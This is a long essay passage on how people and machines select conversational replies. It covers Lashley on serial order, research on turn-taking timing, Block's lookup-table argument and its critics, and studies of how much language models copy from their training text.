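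Not everyone thinks a mechanism answers Ryle's questions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defended theories of inner mental processing, admitted that he was "in trouble" if it was a mistake to give mechanical answers to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* cites Julia Tanney's argument that Fodor's attempts to get out of that trouble fail. Ryle was asking what we mean when we call a remark intelligent, and perhaps no description of machinery could tell us that. But why you told the detective about Tom's flat and didn't tell the stranger is a question about causes, and a mechanism is the right sort of answer to it.

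A mechanism like Seth's may also avoid part of the frame problem. Wheeler thinks it does so within a single kind of situation, because the situation is built into how the mechanism works. The robot never has to discover that there are traps and power sources around it. People, however, can go from a bus stop to a police interview in one day, and something has to activate the right habits each time.

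Dreyfus hoped that the brain does this without rules. He drew on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's studies of smell in rabbits. In Freeman's account, the overall pattern of activity in the rabbit's brain collapses and forms again with every sniff, and past experience shapes the new pattern. Dreyfus suggested that something similar happens in us when our attention shifts. Wheeler objected that past experience leaves the brain with many patterns it could settle into, and the theory doesn't explain why it settles into the relevant one.

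When Wheeler wrote in 2010, no machine could follow a conversation from one subject to another as people do. Language models now do this routinely. In learning to predict text, they learned which earlier parts of a conversation to weigh heavily at a given point and which to ignore, without being given rules of relevance. So a mechanism can select relevant replies on almost any subject, and Descartes was wrong to think that only something beyond mechanism could do it.

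### Why one word does not trigger the next

Speakers have to decide how to order the words of a reply as well as which reply to give. Someone who has decided to refuse the lift, for example, still has to put the refusal into words in some order. The early behaviourists had a theory of how such ordering works, which the neurophysiologist Karl Lashley attacked in a 1951 paper.

On that theory, behaviour is a chain of reflexes in which each movement produces a sensation that triggers the next movement. Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007) summarise Lashley's evidence against it in *The problem of serial order in behavior*. People and animals can continue a series of movements even without the sensations that are supposed to trigger them. Some series are also too fast for each movement to wait for a signal from the last. Mistakes show that later items are ready early. Someone who says "Put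 the oven in the cake" had "oven" prepared at the beginning of the sentence.

Lashley also made up a sentence to show how much a sound depends on its surroundings. It begins "The mill-wright on my right thinks it right that some conventional rite", and goes on to say this rite should symbolise every man's right to write as he pleases. The same sound occurs six times, followed by a different word each time. If the sound alone triggered what came next, the same word should follow every time.

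Even if the trigger in a chain is the last few words together, the chain can't account for how speakers keep track of words over any distance. In "The friends who came with my sister were late", the word "were" depends on "friends", not on "sister", which comes just before it. A speaker can always add more words in between, as in "The friends who came with my sister on the late train were tired".

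Rosenbaum and colleagues add evidence that psychologists have collected since. When speakers accidentally swap two words, they nearly always swap a noun for a noun or a verb for a verb. The researchers' best example is a baseball announcer who means to say "two outs and one run" but says "two out and one runs". The ending sounds like an *s* in "outs", but the announcer pronounces it as a *z*, which is correct after "run". An announcer playing back a recording of the sentence couldn't move the ending to another word and change its sound to fit.

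Lashley's argument counts heavily against Watson's chains. It counts less against Wallace, who thinks that people store whole replies, because a plan for a whole sequence can itself come from memory. A pianist who has memorised a piece, for example, also plays too fast for each note to trigger the next, and has the later notes ready in advance.

There is also a middle way between recalling a plan and making one from nothing. Rosenbaum and colleagues had students recite the first few letters of the alphabet repeatedly, as fast as they could, stressing every other letter. With four letters, the stress always falls on the same ones. With three, a letter stressed in one round is unstressed in the next. The students got through fewer letters when the number was odd, and three was the hardest. From this and similar results with finger tapping, Rosenbaum and colleagues conclude that people make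 a new plan by altering the one they have just used. If that also holds for conversation, which is a bigger step, the caller who said "N C State" a second time may have used the same words because the plan was still there.

Chomsky took up Lashley's argument at the end of his review of Skinner. Lashley had remarked that the "selective mechanisms" speakers use to construct a sentence were difficult to identify, and Chomsky thought that grammar could help. Some rules of a grammar are obligatory and others are optional, and a speaker produces a sentence by selecting a compatible set of optional rules. This describes the alternatives much better than a list of sentences could. But like a list, a grammar permits "Yes, thank you" and "No, it's uphill" equally, so it doesn't explain why a speaker gives one reply and not the other. Chomsky left that question for later investigation, writing that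 it could begin once we know what choices are open to a speaker.

### Planning a reply while listening

Psychologists have at least investigated when speakers settle on a reply. In conversation, the gap between turns averages about 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. In the laboratory, a person needs at least 600 milliseconds to get from an idea to the start of a single common word, and about 1,500 for the simplest sentence. Bögels, Magyari and Levinson (2015) conclude in *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question* that people must begin planning their reply while the other person is still talking.

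"Did you see the game last night?" has seven syllables and so lasts about 1,400 milliseconds. If someone planned "No, who won?" as slowly as people planned the sentences in those experiments, and still answered after the usual gap, they would have to start planning about 1,300 milliseconds before the question ended, when the stranger had got only as far as "Did". Nobody can do this. The speaker may instead leave a longer gap, or say "No" first and plan the rest while saying it. Or the phrase may need less planning because it is ready-made, as Wallace believed his was.

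Bögels and colleagues looked for early planning by recording the electrical activity of people's brains, through electrodes on the scalp, while they answered quiz questions in Dutch. The experimenter had recorded the questions beforehand so that everybody heard exactly the same thing, but gave feedback live, and the participants thought the questions were live too. There were 94 questions, each in two versions. In English, one pair would be "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" and "Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?" The two have nearly the same words and the same answer, but a listener can work out the answer halfway through the first and only at the end of the second.

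People answered the first kind 640 milliseconds after the question ended, on average, and the second kind after 950. Recordings from the 24 participants with usable data suggest why. About half a second after they heard the crucial word, such as "007", the electrical signal changed in a way that the researchers link to preparing speech. In the early version, this happened about 2.4 seconds before the question ended, on average. The change seemed to come mostly from parts of the brain that are active when people find words and prepare their sounds. At about the same time, a rhythm that may reflect where people direct their attention also changed, perhaps because the participants had turned from listening to preparing an answer.

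To check that the change in the signal wasn't just an effect of hearing an informative word, the researchers also played the same questions to another 30 people, who had to remember them for a later test but not answer them. In this group the change was smaller and seemed to come from regions more involved in attention than in language.

This is good evidence that people *can* plan early, but it comes from a quiz in which each question had one right answer, a word or a short phrase. *The role of answer content and length when preparing answers to questions*, which also found early preparation, points out that such questions contain clear cues to the answer. In natural conversation people can often reply in any way they like, and the cues are rarely so clear.

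Other experiments have suggested that planning starts much later. Researchers gave people a second task to do while they listened and spoke, such as tapping their fingers or following a target on a screen, and looked for when talking interfered with it. While people listened, they did worse on the second task mainly in the last half second of the other person's turn. Bögels and colleagues reply that one of these studies did not control when the listener had enough information to start planning. In another, people heard a computer voice name one row of pictures and then named the other row themselves, so they were not answering anything.

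*Working Together* raises the more general doubt that it would be odd for people to choose to listen and plan at the same time, since both take mental effort. Recordings of ordinary talk can't easily settle this, because a transcript rarely shows when the listener had heard enough to begin planning. But *Timing in Conversation*, which reviews the experiments, concludes that people can plan while they listen, and that doing so helps them answer quickly.

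In the quiz, though, a head start of more than two seconds made people's answers only about 300 milliseconds faster. So people who had an answer must usually have been holding it back. This agrees with a model by Stephen Levinson and Francisco Torreira, in which speakers plan a reply as soon as they can but start speaking only when they detect that the other person's turn is ending.

Torreira, Bögels and Levinson (2015), in *Breathing for answering*, found support for the second half of this model in seven recorded conversations between pairs of Dutch speakers, who wore belts that measured their breathing. The most common gap between question and answer was 100 milliseconds when people did not breathe in first and 576 milliseconds when they did. The breath usually began just after the question ended. Torreira and colleagues concluded that something in the last part of the question triggered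 whichever came first, the breath or the words. An ultrasound study of speakers' mouths, *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences*, also found that the physical preparation for speaking comes later than the planning.

The breath a speaker takes before a turn gets the body ready to speak, but is little evidence of how the speaker arrived at the words. *Central nervous system control of breathing in natural conversation turn-taking* examined brain scans of people chatting to a person or a robot. The researchers expected these breaths to go with activity in areas that anticipate the turn, but found the activity mainly in the networks that control breathing, such as the brainstem.

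### A reply on the tip of the tongue

These results bear on Wallace's observation that people often seem to have a reply ready before the other person has finished speaking. He used this observation to support his claim that casual talk is stateless.

He was right that people have replies ready early and that some come to mind almost by themselves. More than 90 per cent of the people in Bögels and colleagues' memory group, who had no reason to answer anything, reported automatically trying to find the answers. A behaviourist could fairly call "James Bond" an intraverbal response to "007", meaning a response prompted by other words.

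But the memory group and the quiz group heard the same questions, and the signs of preparing to speak were much clearer in the quiz group, which had to reply. The word "007" may have brought "James Bond" to mind in both groups. Whether the participants got ready to say it depended on their task. One can count the instructions as part of the stimulus, but then "007" alone did not trigger the reply. A knee-jerk, by contrast, follows the tap whatever the doctor has asked you to do, and you cannot delay it for two seconds until the doctor stops speaking.

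Early replies are also odd evidence that each reply depends only on the last remark, since a reply that is ready halfway through the remark can't depend on all of it. Such a reply may still fit if the first half was enough, as in the quiz, or if it is an "uh-huh" that fits nearly everything. Otherwise you must be using other information. *The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue* tests the idea that people can begin planning as soon as they can anticipate the other person's message. They could do this with the help of the conversation so far, what the two of them both know, and general knowledge about the speaker. When Tom rings up the next morning and begins "Did you see...", you may well have your answer ready by the third word because you remember the magazine. If the stranger at the bus stop began the same way, you would have to hear the rest of the question.

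*Natural language processing models reveal neural dynamics of human conversation* compared recordings from inside people's brains during unscripted conversations with the internal activity of language models that had processed the same words. The models' activity helped predict brain activity during both listening and speaking. The match was weaker when the participants took part in an artificial dialogue instead of a real one. So brain activity while people talk reflects what they are saying in that particular conversation. But this would probably be true even of someone repeating a familiar story, and the comparison doesn't show how speakers arrive at one remark instead of another.

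A listener who plans a reply early must also be able to change it. If Tom asks, "Did you see the game I left on your stairs?", someone who had "No, who won?" ready by the word "game" has to drop it within a second. People sometimes fail to do this and answer the question they expected. Wallace's half-listening party guest runs the same risk, because "uh-huh" can pass as a reply for a long time but doesn't answer a question like "Who won?"

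## Could a complete table of replies hold a conversation?

Choosing a reply is hard largely because people keep saying things nobody has prepared for. A speaker with a reply ready for every possible conversation would only have to find the right one. A list that pairs each possible input with a stored output is called a *lookup table*, and philosophers have asked whether a machine that used a complete one to converse would be intelligent.

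In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, remarked that one could in principle design a machine with a complete set of responses to all possible stimuli (quoted in Shieber, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, 2007). They thought that such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking, but that it "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking". They concluded that a definition of thinking must take account of how a machine arrives at its responses, as McDermott notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). Ned Block reached the same conclusion in 1981 by a much more careful argument.

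### The definition Block wanted to refute

Block argued against the view that being intelligent is simply being able to talk sensibly. The Turing test is the obvious way to state that view, but he thought its reliance on a judge was a weakness. A judge might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical, or accept a stupid one. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private.

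Block therefore dropped the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could say which replies are sensible without using words like "intelligent". He doubted that anyone could, but he wanted to give behaviourists the best possible case.

Block then considered saying that an intelligent thing is one that *tends* to reply sensibly. That would exclude some intelligent people, such as a spy pretending to be a fool or someone who is paralysed. So he replaced the tendency with a capacity, meaning what a thing would do if its motives and its muscles, or their equivalents, were in the right state. The spy has the capacity to talk sense but chooses not to use it. Block finally defined conversational intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be".

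The last phrase means that a machine must be able to answer even the questions that nobody happened to ask, so it cannot qualify by getting lucky with the questions it is asked.

This is a strong position for a behaviourist. A good actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without being in pain, so pain can't just be a way of behaving. But it is hard to see how anyone without intelligence could fake it perfectly on every subject, so Block had to describe something that could.

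### A machine that only searches

Suppose the test lasts an hour. A keyboard has a limited number of keys, and a typist can press only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagined a large and clever team going through all of them and keeping those in which one of the two parties makes sense throughout. Even nonsense would count as a sensible reply if the other party had typed "Let's see you talk nonsense".

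The machine stores the conversations that the team has kept, and all it does is look up replies in them. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, picks one and types out its fourth.

Block also described a tidier version, in which the team writes one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge could type next, and so on, forming a tree. To keep the replies consistent, the team imagines how one particular person would answer. Block suggested his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions. A very small piece of the tree might look like this, with the judge's remarks in capitals.

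A complete table of replies would list a response for every point a conversation could reach. For example, if someone types "Good morning," the table might give "Good morning, dear. Mind my foot." If the person then asks "Why?", the listed reply is "I dropped an iron on it." If they ask "Do you play chess?" instead, it is "My nephew does. I can't sit still." Each reply depends on the whole exchange so far, so "Why?" could get a different answer at another point in the conversation.

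LET'S SEE YOU TALK NONSENSE.
└─ Custard the Tuesday, by all means.
   └─ WHY?
      └─ Because you asked me to.
```

In the full tree, each remark in capitals would have an enormous number of alternatives, because the judge can type anything, while each reply would have none. The judge's "WHY?" occurs twice here and gets different replies because the machine reaches it by different paths. The replies are all canned, but they depend on the earlier conversation, so the machine could even complain that it had already told the judge about the iron.

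McDermott points out that the table would also have to store how long to wait before each reply. Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both at the same speed would be recognisable as a machine.

The machine would have no information about events after the team finished its work. Block replied that a person can be intelligent without having heard the news, and that the team could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had been away for twenty-five years.

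### The intelligence of a toaster

Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it types a good pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation, and the team would congratulate that colleague. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block later compared the machine to a jukebox. This comparison is better because a jukebox responds to requests by playing something that a talented person made earlier.

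Block claimed only that some ways of producing sensible replies do not count as intelligent. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, he thought, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. He also thought that a machine could be intelligent without working as we do. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but whose minds work by quite different methods, and he said it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

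He supported this case with two comparisons, one of them with a two-way radio. If you talk to an intelligent person over a radio, sensible replies come out of it, but nobody gives the radio credit for them. Like the radio, the table passes on other people's intelligence. But the person at the far end of a radio has to hear your question before answering it, whereas the team has finished its work before the judge sits down. So the table itself has the capacity to reply sensibly, which the radio lacks, and this is why only the table is a counterexample to the definition.

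The other comparison was with a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with the black pieces against one and the white pieces against the other. He waits for the first grandmaster to move and makes the same move against the second. Then he copies the second grandmaster's answer in his game against the first. Both games are brilliant, because the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. (Block had heard from a colleague that the story was true.)

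Block used Jones to answer the complaint that he was giving "intelligent" a new meaning by making it depend on what goes on inside. When we find out how Jones got his moves, we stop thinking that he is a genius, but we don't feel that we have changed the meaning of a word, because we had assumed all along that he thought of the moves himself.

Block considered the table unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because its replies come from other people. He added in a footnote that an identical machine would be just as stupid if it had come into being by a cosmic accident. He called the missing quality "richness" and admitted that he couldn't say much about what it was. He thought he didn't need to, because we don't need a better definition of life to reject one that implies paper clips are alive. That is fair, but it means his argument depends on our agreeing that the table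 is as plainly unintelligent as a paper clip is lifeless.

### How large the table would be

Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large, and estimated the number of possible conversations. He started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations.

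The tree is much smaller because it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type. The number of branches depends only on the possible choices for the judge's 50 sentences, and comes to 10<sup>750</sup>. The table below shows how the tree grows.

| Judge's turn | Replies needed for that turn | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>15</sup> | Synapses in a human brain, on a high estimate |
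| 2 | 10<sup>30</sup> | |
| 6 | 10<sup>90</sup> | Bits the universe could store, leaving out gravity |
| 8 | 10<sup>120</sup> | Bits the universe could store, including gravity |
| 50 | 10<sup>750</sup> | |

The usual estimates for the number of synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in a human brain are between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>. A brain that used one synapse for each reply would therefore use them all on replies to the judge's first remark. Shieber takes the figures for the universe from physics. The larger comes from a principle that the surface area of a region of space limits how much information it can hold, and the smaller from a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd. A reply takes up more than one bit, so the tree would exceed the universe's storage capacity by the eighth turn at the latest.

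Block's 10<sup>15</sup> was a guess, but the tree would still be far too big for the universe if the judge had only a thousand possible remarks to choose from at each turn. It would have as many branches as a brain has synapses after five turns instead of one, and 10<sup>150</sup> branches after 50 turns. McDermott's more realistic number is larger than Block's. He allowed remarks of up to 500 characters, made mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and estimated that there are more than 10<sup>367</sup> of them. The universe could not hold even the replies to that many possible first remarks. He put the whole tree at about 10<sup>17,500</sup> branches, though 50 turns at his own figure would make it 10<sup>18,350</sup>.

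So nobody converses from a complete table, and nobody could learn one. Eighty years contain about two and a half billion seconds, so someone who learned a new reply every second from birth, without sleeping, would by age 80 know about one in 400,000 of the replies needed for Block's first turn.

The same calculation applies to a history of rewards. If people could give a reply only after somebody had rewarded it in exactly the same conversation, they would have almost nothing to say. What they learn in one conversation must carry over to similar ones, as Skinner also believed.

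### Why a smaller table needs something more

This does not count against Wallace's view, because he never thought that people had a complete table. A brain could presumably hold as many categories as A.L.I.C.E. had, with default replies for inputs that none of them matched.

Block himself thought that something of the kind might do surprisingly well. He pointed out that real people in a long test would misread questions, get bored, answer by free association, or complain about the test. So a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a fairly small number of trees and some of ELIZA's tricks. Wallace's description of a party is similar.

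But a complete table can select its replies by exact matching only because it is complete. Every conversation has its own entry, so the machine never has to treat one remark as similar to another. If we remove most of the entries, people will soon type something that has no entry. The machine must then either treat the remark like one that does have an entry or change the subject, and something has to determine which it does.

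Counting the words that two remarks share does not show whether they need the same reply. At the bus stop, "Could you walk to the bridge?" and "Could you walk from the bridge?" differ by one word, but if the hill starts at the bridge, the person with the bad foot has to answer them differently. "Would it help if I dropped you at the bridge?" shares few words with "Could you walk from the bridge?", but it needs much the same answer. A.L.I.C.E.'s botmasters decided beforehand which similarities mattered.

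McDermott considers how to shrink the complete table without making its replies worse. Suppose the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and adds that there will be a question about it later. The complete table has a separate branch for every possible name, and these branches are identical except for the name. Replacing them all with one branch and a place to store the name would save a vast amount of space, but the program would then be storing a fact about the judge and using it when it became relevant.

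That is why McDermott insists that anyone who argues from Block's machine must keep the table complete. He writes that "one man's tricks are another man's trade", meaning that a trick for saving space may be ordinary programming, and perhaps a step towards an intelligent program. Each trick replaces some stored replies with a way of working them out. Nobody knows how much of the table would be left once the machine was small enough to fit in a head, and Wallace's claim depends on the answer.

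### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block said it didn't matter whether such a table could be built, because he was attacking a claim about what "intelligent" *means*. He later compared unintelligent machines that pass the Turing test with married bachelors. If "intelligent" meant able to pass the test, neither could exist in any universe, whatever its physical laws, so one imaginable machine of this kind is enough to refute the definition. The argument works only against people who offer passing the test as a definition of intelligence, and philosophers disagree about whether Turing did.

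In 1981 Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible, we could store unlimited information in a small space, and creatures the size of electrons might do the recording for us. Shieber answers that the storage limit based on surface area holds however finely matter divides. In a later account, Block said that the machine was "too big to exist".

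Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, but he argues that in a real test, a short conversation is enough to show that a real machine isn't using a table.

Shieber's argument begins with a dartboard that is partly red. If you throw 100 darts at random and 75 land in the red, the red part probably covers at least half the board. In the same way, a judge could put to a machine 100 remarks picked at random from all possible remarks. If the machine replies sensibly to 75 of them, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible remarks is below about 1 in 500. With 1,000 remarks and the same success rate, the chance is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. Shieber borrowed this idea from *interactive proofs* in computer science, in which one party convinces another by answering random questions until luck is no longer a believable explanation.

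The second part of Shieber's argument is that a machine that handles half of all possible remarks from memory needs a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He assumes that each English word carries about five bits of information, equivalent to a choice among 32 equally likely words, so each extra word multiplies the number of possible conversations by 32. After about 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute, there are more conversations than the universe could store, even if it could hold 10<sup>200</sup> bits, a figure he knew was far too high. If it could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

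Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, tightened the limit. A machine that used the whole universe as its memory could converse for about 37 seconds if it could retrieve its replies in time. But signals can't travel faster than light, so it couldn't fetch a reply from the other side of the universe before the judge lost patience. Allowing for this reduced the time to 27 seconds, and applying the storage limit based on surface area reduced it to 18. A ball a mile in radius, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

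So if a machine talks sensibly for several minutes with a judge who may ask anything, it isn't reading its replies from a complete table. Shieber claims only that Block's table gives us no reason to doubt that such a machine is intelligent, not that it must be.

The dartboard argument also requires the judge's remarks to be a fair sample of everything anyone could say. Small talk is far from a fair sample, so a program with good answers to the most common remarks could get through a few minutes at a bus stop, just as someone who always threw at the same part of the dartboard might hit red every time. Shieber has ruled out a complete table, but not a small one that happens to cover what people say to it.

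The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already suggested to Block that the definition of intelligence might include a limit on size, making it the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosion in the resources needed. Block thought this gave him what he wanted, because it made intelligence depend partly on how the replies are produced. But he asked whether the explosion had to be avoided altogether or only put off for long enough. Human thinking may only put it off, so the first reading might make us unintelligent. A table might put it off for the length of a short test, so the second reading might count the table as intelligent. Shieber's figures largely remove the second problem, since they show that a table can put off the explosion for only a few seconds. Shieber agrees with Block that we need some condition on the inside of the machine, and adds that we can check it from the outside.

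### Is something wrong with the way it talks?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On this view, the example supports a kind of behaviourism. Ben-Yami sides with Wittgenstein, who held that, as far as psychology is concerned, there might be chaos inside us.

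For this to work, the machine must behave differently from an intelligent speaker in some way that Block overlooked. One possible difference would appear in a second conversation. If a judge repeats the first hour word for word, the tree version will give the same replies with the same pauses, when almost anyone else would say "You've asked me that already". McDermott points out that the table could not pass if judges were able to compare notes. Another possible difference would appear at the end of the hour, when the table has no more replies. A third involves the world outside the conversation. The machine can type that its foot hurts, but it has no foot, and it can't look out of the window to see whether it is raining.

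Block replied that a team could cover two hours, or any other fixed length, in the same way as one hour. He added that people run out too, since few of us could keep up a conversation for ninety years. A behaviourist might say that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. But this answer treats memory, motivation and the understanding of language as separate parts of the mind, and a behaviourist isn't supposed to rely on such parts.

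Block imagined a robot that could respond to the world around it. Our senses can distinguish only a limited number of sights and sounds, so only a finite number of sequences of them can reach us in a given time. In principle, a team could list every sequence and store a movement for each. For example, the robot would look out of the window when you asked about the rain.

McDermott found this robot much harder to imagine than the typing machine. Its table would have to cover everything that could physically happen around it, including a jet passing overhead and every shot an opponent might play at ping-pong. If a robot behaved exactly as a person does in all those situations, it would be less obvious that it was no more intelligent than a toaster. So Block can meet each difference in behaviour by enlarging the table, but each time he asks us to judge a stranger case, and our judgements about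 such cases deserve less trust.

### Could the table be an intelligent program in disguise?

McDermott challenges the verdict even for the typing machine. Suppose somebody has written a program that talks as Aunt Bertha would. It stores her beliefs, including that her husband's name is Herb. It reads each remark, uses the beliefs to work out a reply, adds whatever it has learned to its stored beliefs, and waits for the next remark. McDermott asks us to allow that such a program could be intelligent, leaving aside whether it would have experiences.

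Now suppose that storage is unlimited and an engineer wants faster answers. She runs the program beforehand on every possible opening remark and stores what it prints. When the judge types something, the machine prints the stored reply, and the program takes over from there. Then she does the same for every possible second remark, and every third, until she has covered the whole hour. "Herb" is now already in the stored reply to every question that calls for it. The machine no longer uses the beliefs, so she deletes them, leaving Block's tree.

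Programmers routinely do this on a small scale when they have a computer calculate in advance whatever doesn't depend on the user. No step changes what the judge would see, and McDermott can't find a plausible step at which the program stopped being intelligent.

McDermott also thinks that running a program is a better way to make the table than using Block's team. If a crowd of tiny actors each prepared Aunt Bertha's answer to one of the things the judge might type next, the judge would really be talking to the actors, even if they worked two turns, three turns or the whole conversation ahead. He therefore rules out any table that people have written by acting out every conversation, but a program can make the table without actors.

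McDermott argues that the table seems stupid because people picture a clerk inside the machine who looks things up without understanding them. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, for instance, compare the machine to someone who can find a square root only by looking it up in a table. McDermott replies that there is no clerk, and that we should compare a person with the whole system, including the table.

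McDermott's argument is weakest where he asks which step removes the intelligence. A man can go bald one hair at a time, although no single hair's loss makes him bald. Here each step moves some of the work of answering from the conversation to the preparation. The program does all of that work while the judge is typing, and the finished table does none of it. If being intelligent involves doing some of the work during the conversation, then intelligence could be lost gradually. McDermott concludes only that we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent, and his argument does support that.

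Whichever of them is right about intelligence, the table doesn't remove the need to choose replies. In Block's version the team chose them, and in McDermott's the program chose them when the engineer ran it on each remark. Only in the table that arose by cosmic accident did nothing choose the replies, and those would make sense only by luck. As McDermott says, nearly all the tables that could arise at random would print gibberish.

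## Do language models answer from stored text?

A.L.I.C.E. could talk only about things its botmasters had foreseen. Language models talk fluently about almost anything, and nobody wrote their replies beforehand. But they learned from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so one might suspect that they are repeating pieces of it. If so, they would give Wallace a far better example of canned conversation than his own program.

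### One word at a time

A language model is in effect a very large formula. It takes in text, cut into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. To get a reply, a program feeds in the conversation so far, picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the reply. If someone types "Did you see the game last night?", the program might pick "No" first. On the next run the text includes "No", and "who" becomes a likely next token.

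The numbers inside the formula are its *parameters*. Developers set them during training, and they normally stay the same while people talk to the model. But the model computes each reply from the whole conversation so far, up to some maximum length. Its replies are therefore not stateless in Wallace's sense.

The parameters can't encode a list of replies like Block's, because there are far too few of them. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied three models whose developers have published all the training text. The largest, OLMo 3, has 32 billion parameters. Each parameter is a single number, but even if it could hold a whole reply, OLMo 3 would have replies to only about one in 31,000 of Block's 10<sup>15</sup> opening remarks. With a trillion parameters it would have replies to one in a thousand, and none for the second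 turn. The parameters also can't hold a full copy of the training text, which is about six trillion tokens, or nearly 190 for each parameter.

Engineers have built something closer to a lookup table from text. An *n-gram model*, an idea that goes back to Shannon, takes the last few words, finds every place where they occur in a large collection, and counts what came next. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, this would work perfectly if the collection contained every reasonable sentence several times, because the program could then look up pages of context. No collection is that large, so in practice the sequences are limited to four or five words. Given "London is the biggest city in", a model that uses three-word sequences uses only "city in" to predict the next word, and may well continue with "France".

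Language models partly behave like counts of word sequences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Timothy Nguyen that a rule based on word sequences in the training text can match a model's top prediction up to 68–79 per cent of the time. But the best rule may differ from one word to the next, so something still has to select it. The resemblance also weakens as models grow. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared models with a table of five-word sequences and found a correlation of 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

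### How much do models copy?

Language models do store some long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered two whole novels almost word for word from a commercial model. Those researchers were trying to extract the books, but Barmina and colleagues wanted to know how often models copy text when nobody is trying to make them.

Barmina and colleagues collected about 10,000 outputs from each model in each of several conditions and searched the model's entire training text for matches to each one. Short matches mean little in a search this large. Even the human-written sentences used as prompts, none of which occurred whole in the training text, shared a run of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average. The researchers therefore focused on runs of at least 50 tokens, roughly 150 to 200 characters.

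| What the model received | Outputs with a run of 50 or more tokens from the training text |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence on a subject close to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The models copied most when they had nothing to respond to, producing mostly software licences, code, coding exercises and other text that appears repeatedly on the web. After an everyday sentence, they rarely copied long passages, and most of the outputs that matched the training text in full were short ones such as "Thank you!", much like the stock replies that people reuse whole.

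These three were *base models*, which have not been further trained as chatbots, and they were continuing sentences, not answering users. Chatbots may copy more or less than they did. Barmina and colleagues also excluded 826 of their 2,000 everyday English sentences before testing OLMo 3, because those sentences already appeared in full in its training text. Volunteers had written the sentences for an online collection, so some matches may come from copies of that collection. Still, people and models alike often produce short sentences that are not new.

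The best source for a direct comparison with people is a slightly older study of chatbots, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks and looked for strings of at least 50 characters, about nine words, that also appeared in ten terabytes of web pages. Such strings made up between 7 and 15 per cent of the chatbots' text, depending on the model. Explanations contained at least three times as much of this material as creative writing. Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5 per cent of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained one of 1,000.

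Aerni and colleagues then searched for such strings in stories, explanations and film reviews that people had written on the same subjects. The median share of text made up of these strings was zero for all three kinds of writing, so at least half of the human texts contained none. The chatbots' medians went as high as 7.5 per cent. The human average for film reviews was over 7 per cent, but that was because some people had copied their reviews. Of the 135 reviews that were at least four-fifths copied, 101 repeated older reviews from the same site and 21 came from other sites.

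So these chatbots reused more wording than people did, though most of their text matched nothing. Phrases that anybody might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", also meet the 50-character threshold. Pawley would call that phrase a formula, and a person who wrote it would not be copying from a particular source.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched the training text for passages similar in meaning to what models wrote, since a search for identical words would miss paraphrases. They had two families of small models continue the first 1,000 tokens of 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers, none of them in the training text. One family's continuations were about as close in meaning to something in the training text as human writing was, and the other's were slightly closer. When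 the models wrote without a text to continue, their output was closer to the training text than their continuations were.

New wording alone is not much of an achievement, since a random string of words is also new. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) had expert readers judge text written by models, and reports that text with more unusual word sequences often made less sense. The copying figures rule out a store of whole replies, but they don't explain how the new sentences come to fit what the other person said.

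### From Dallas to Austin

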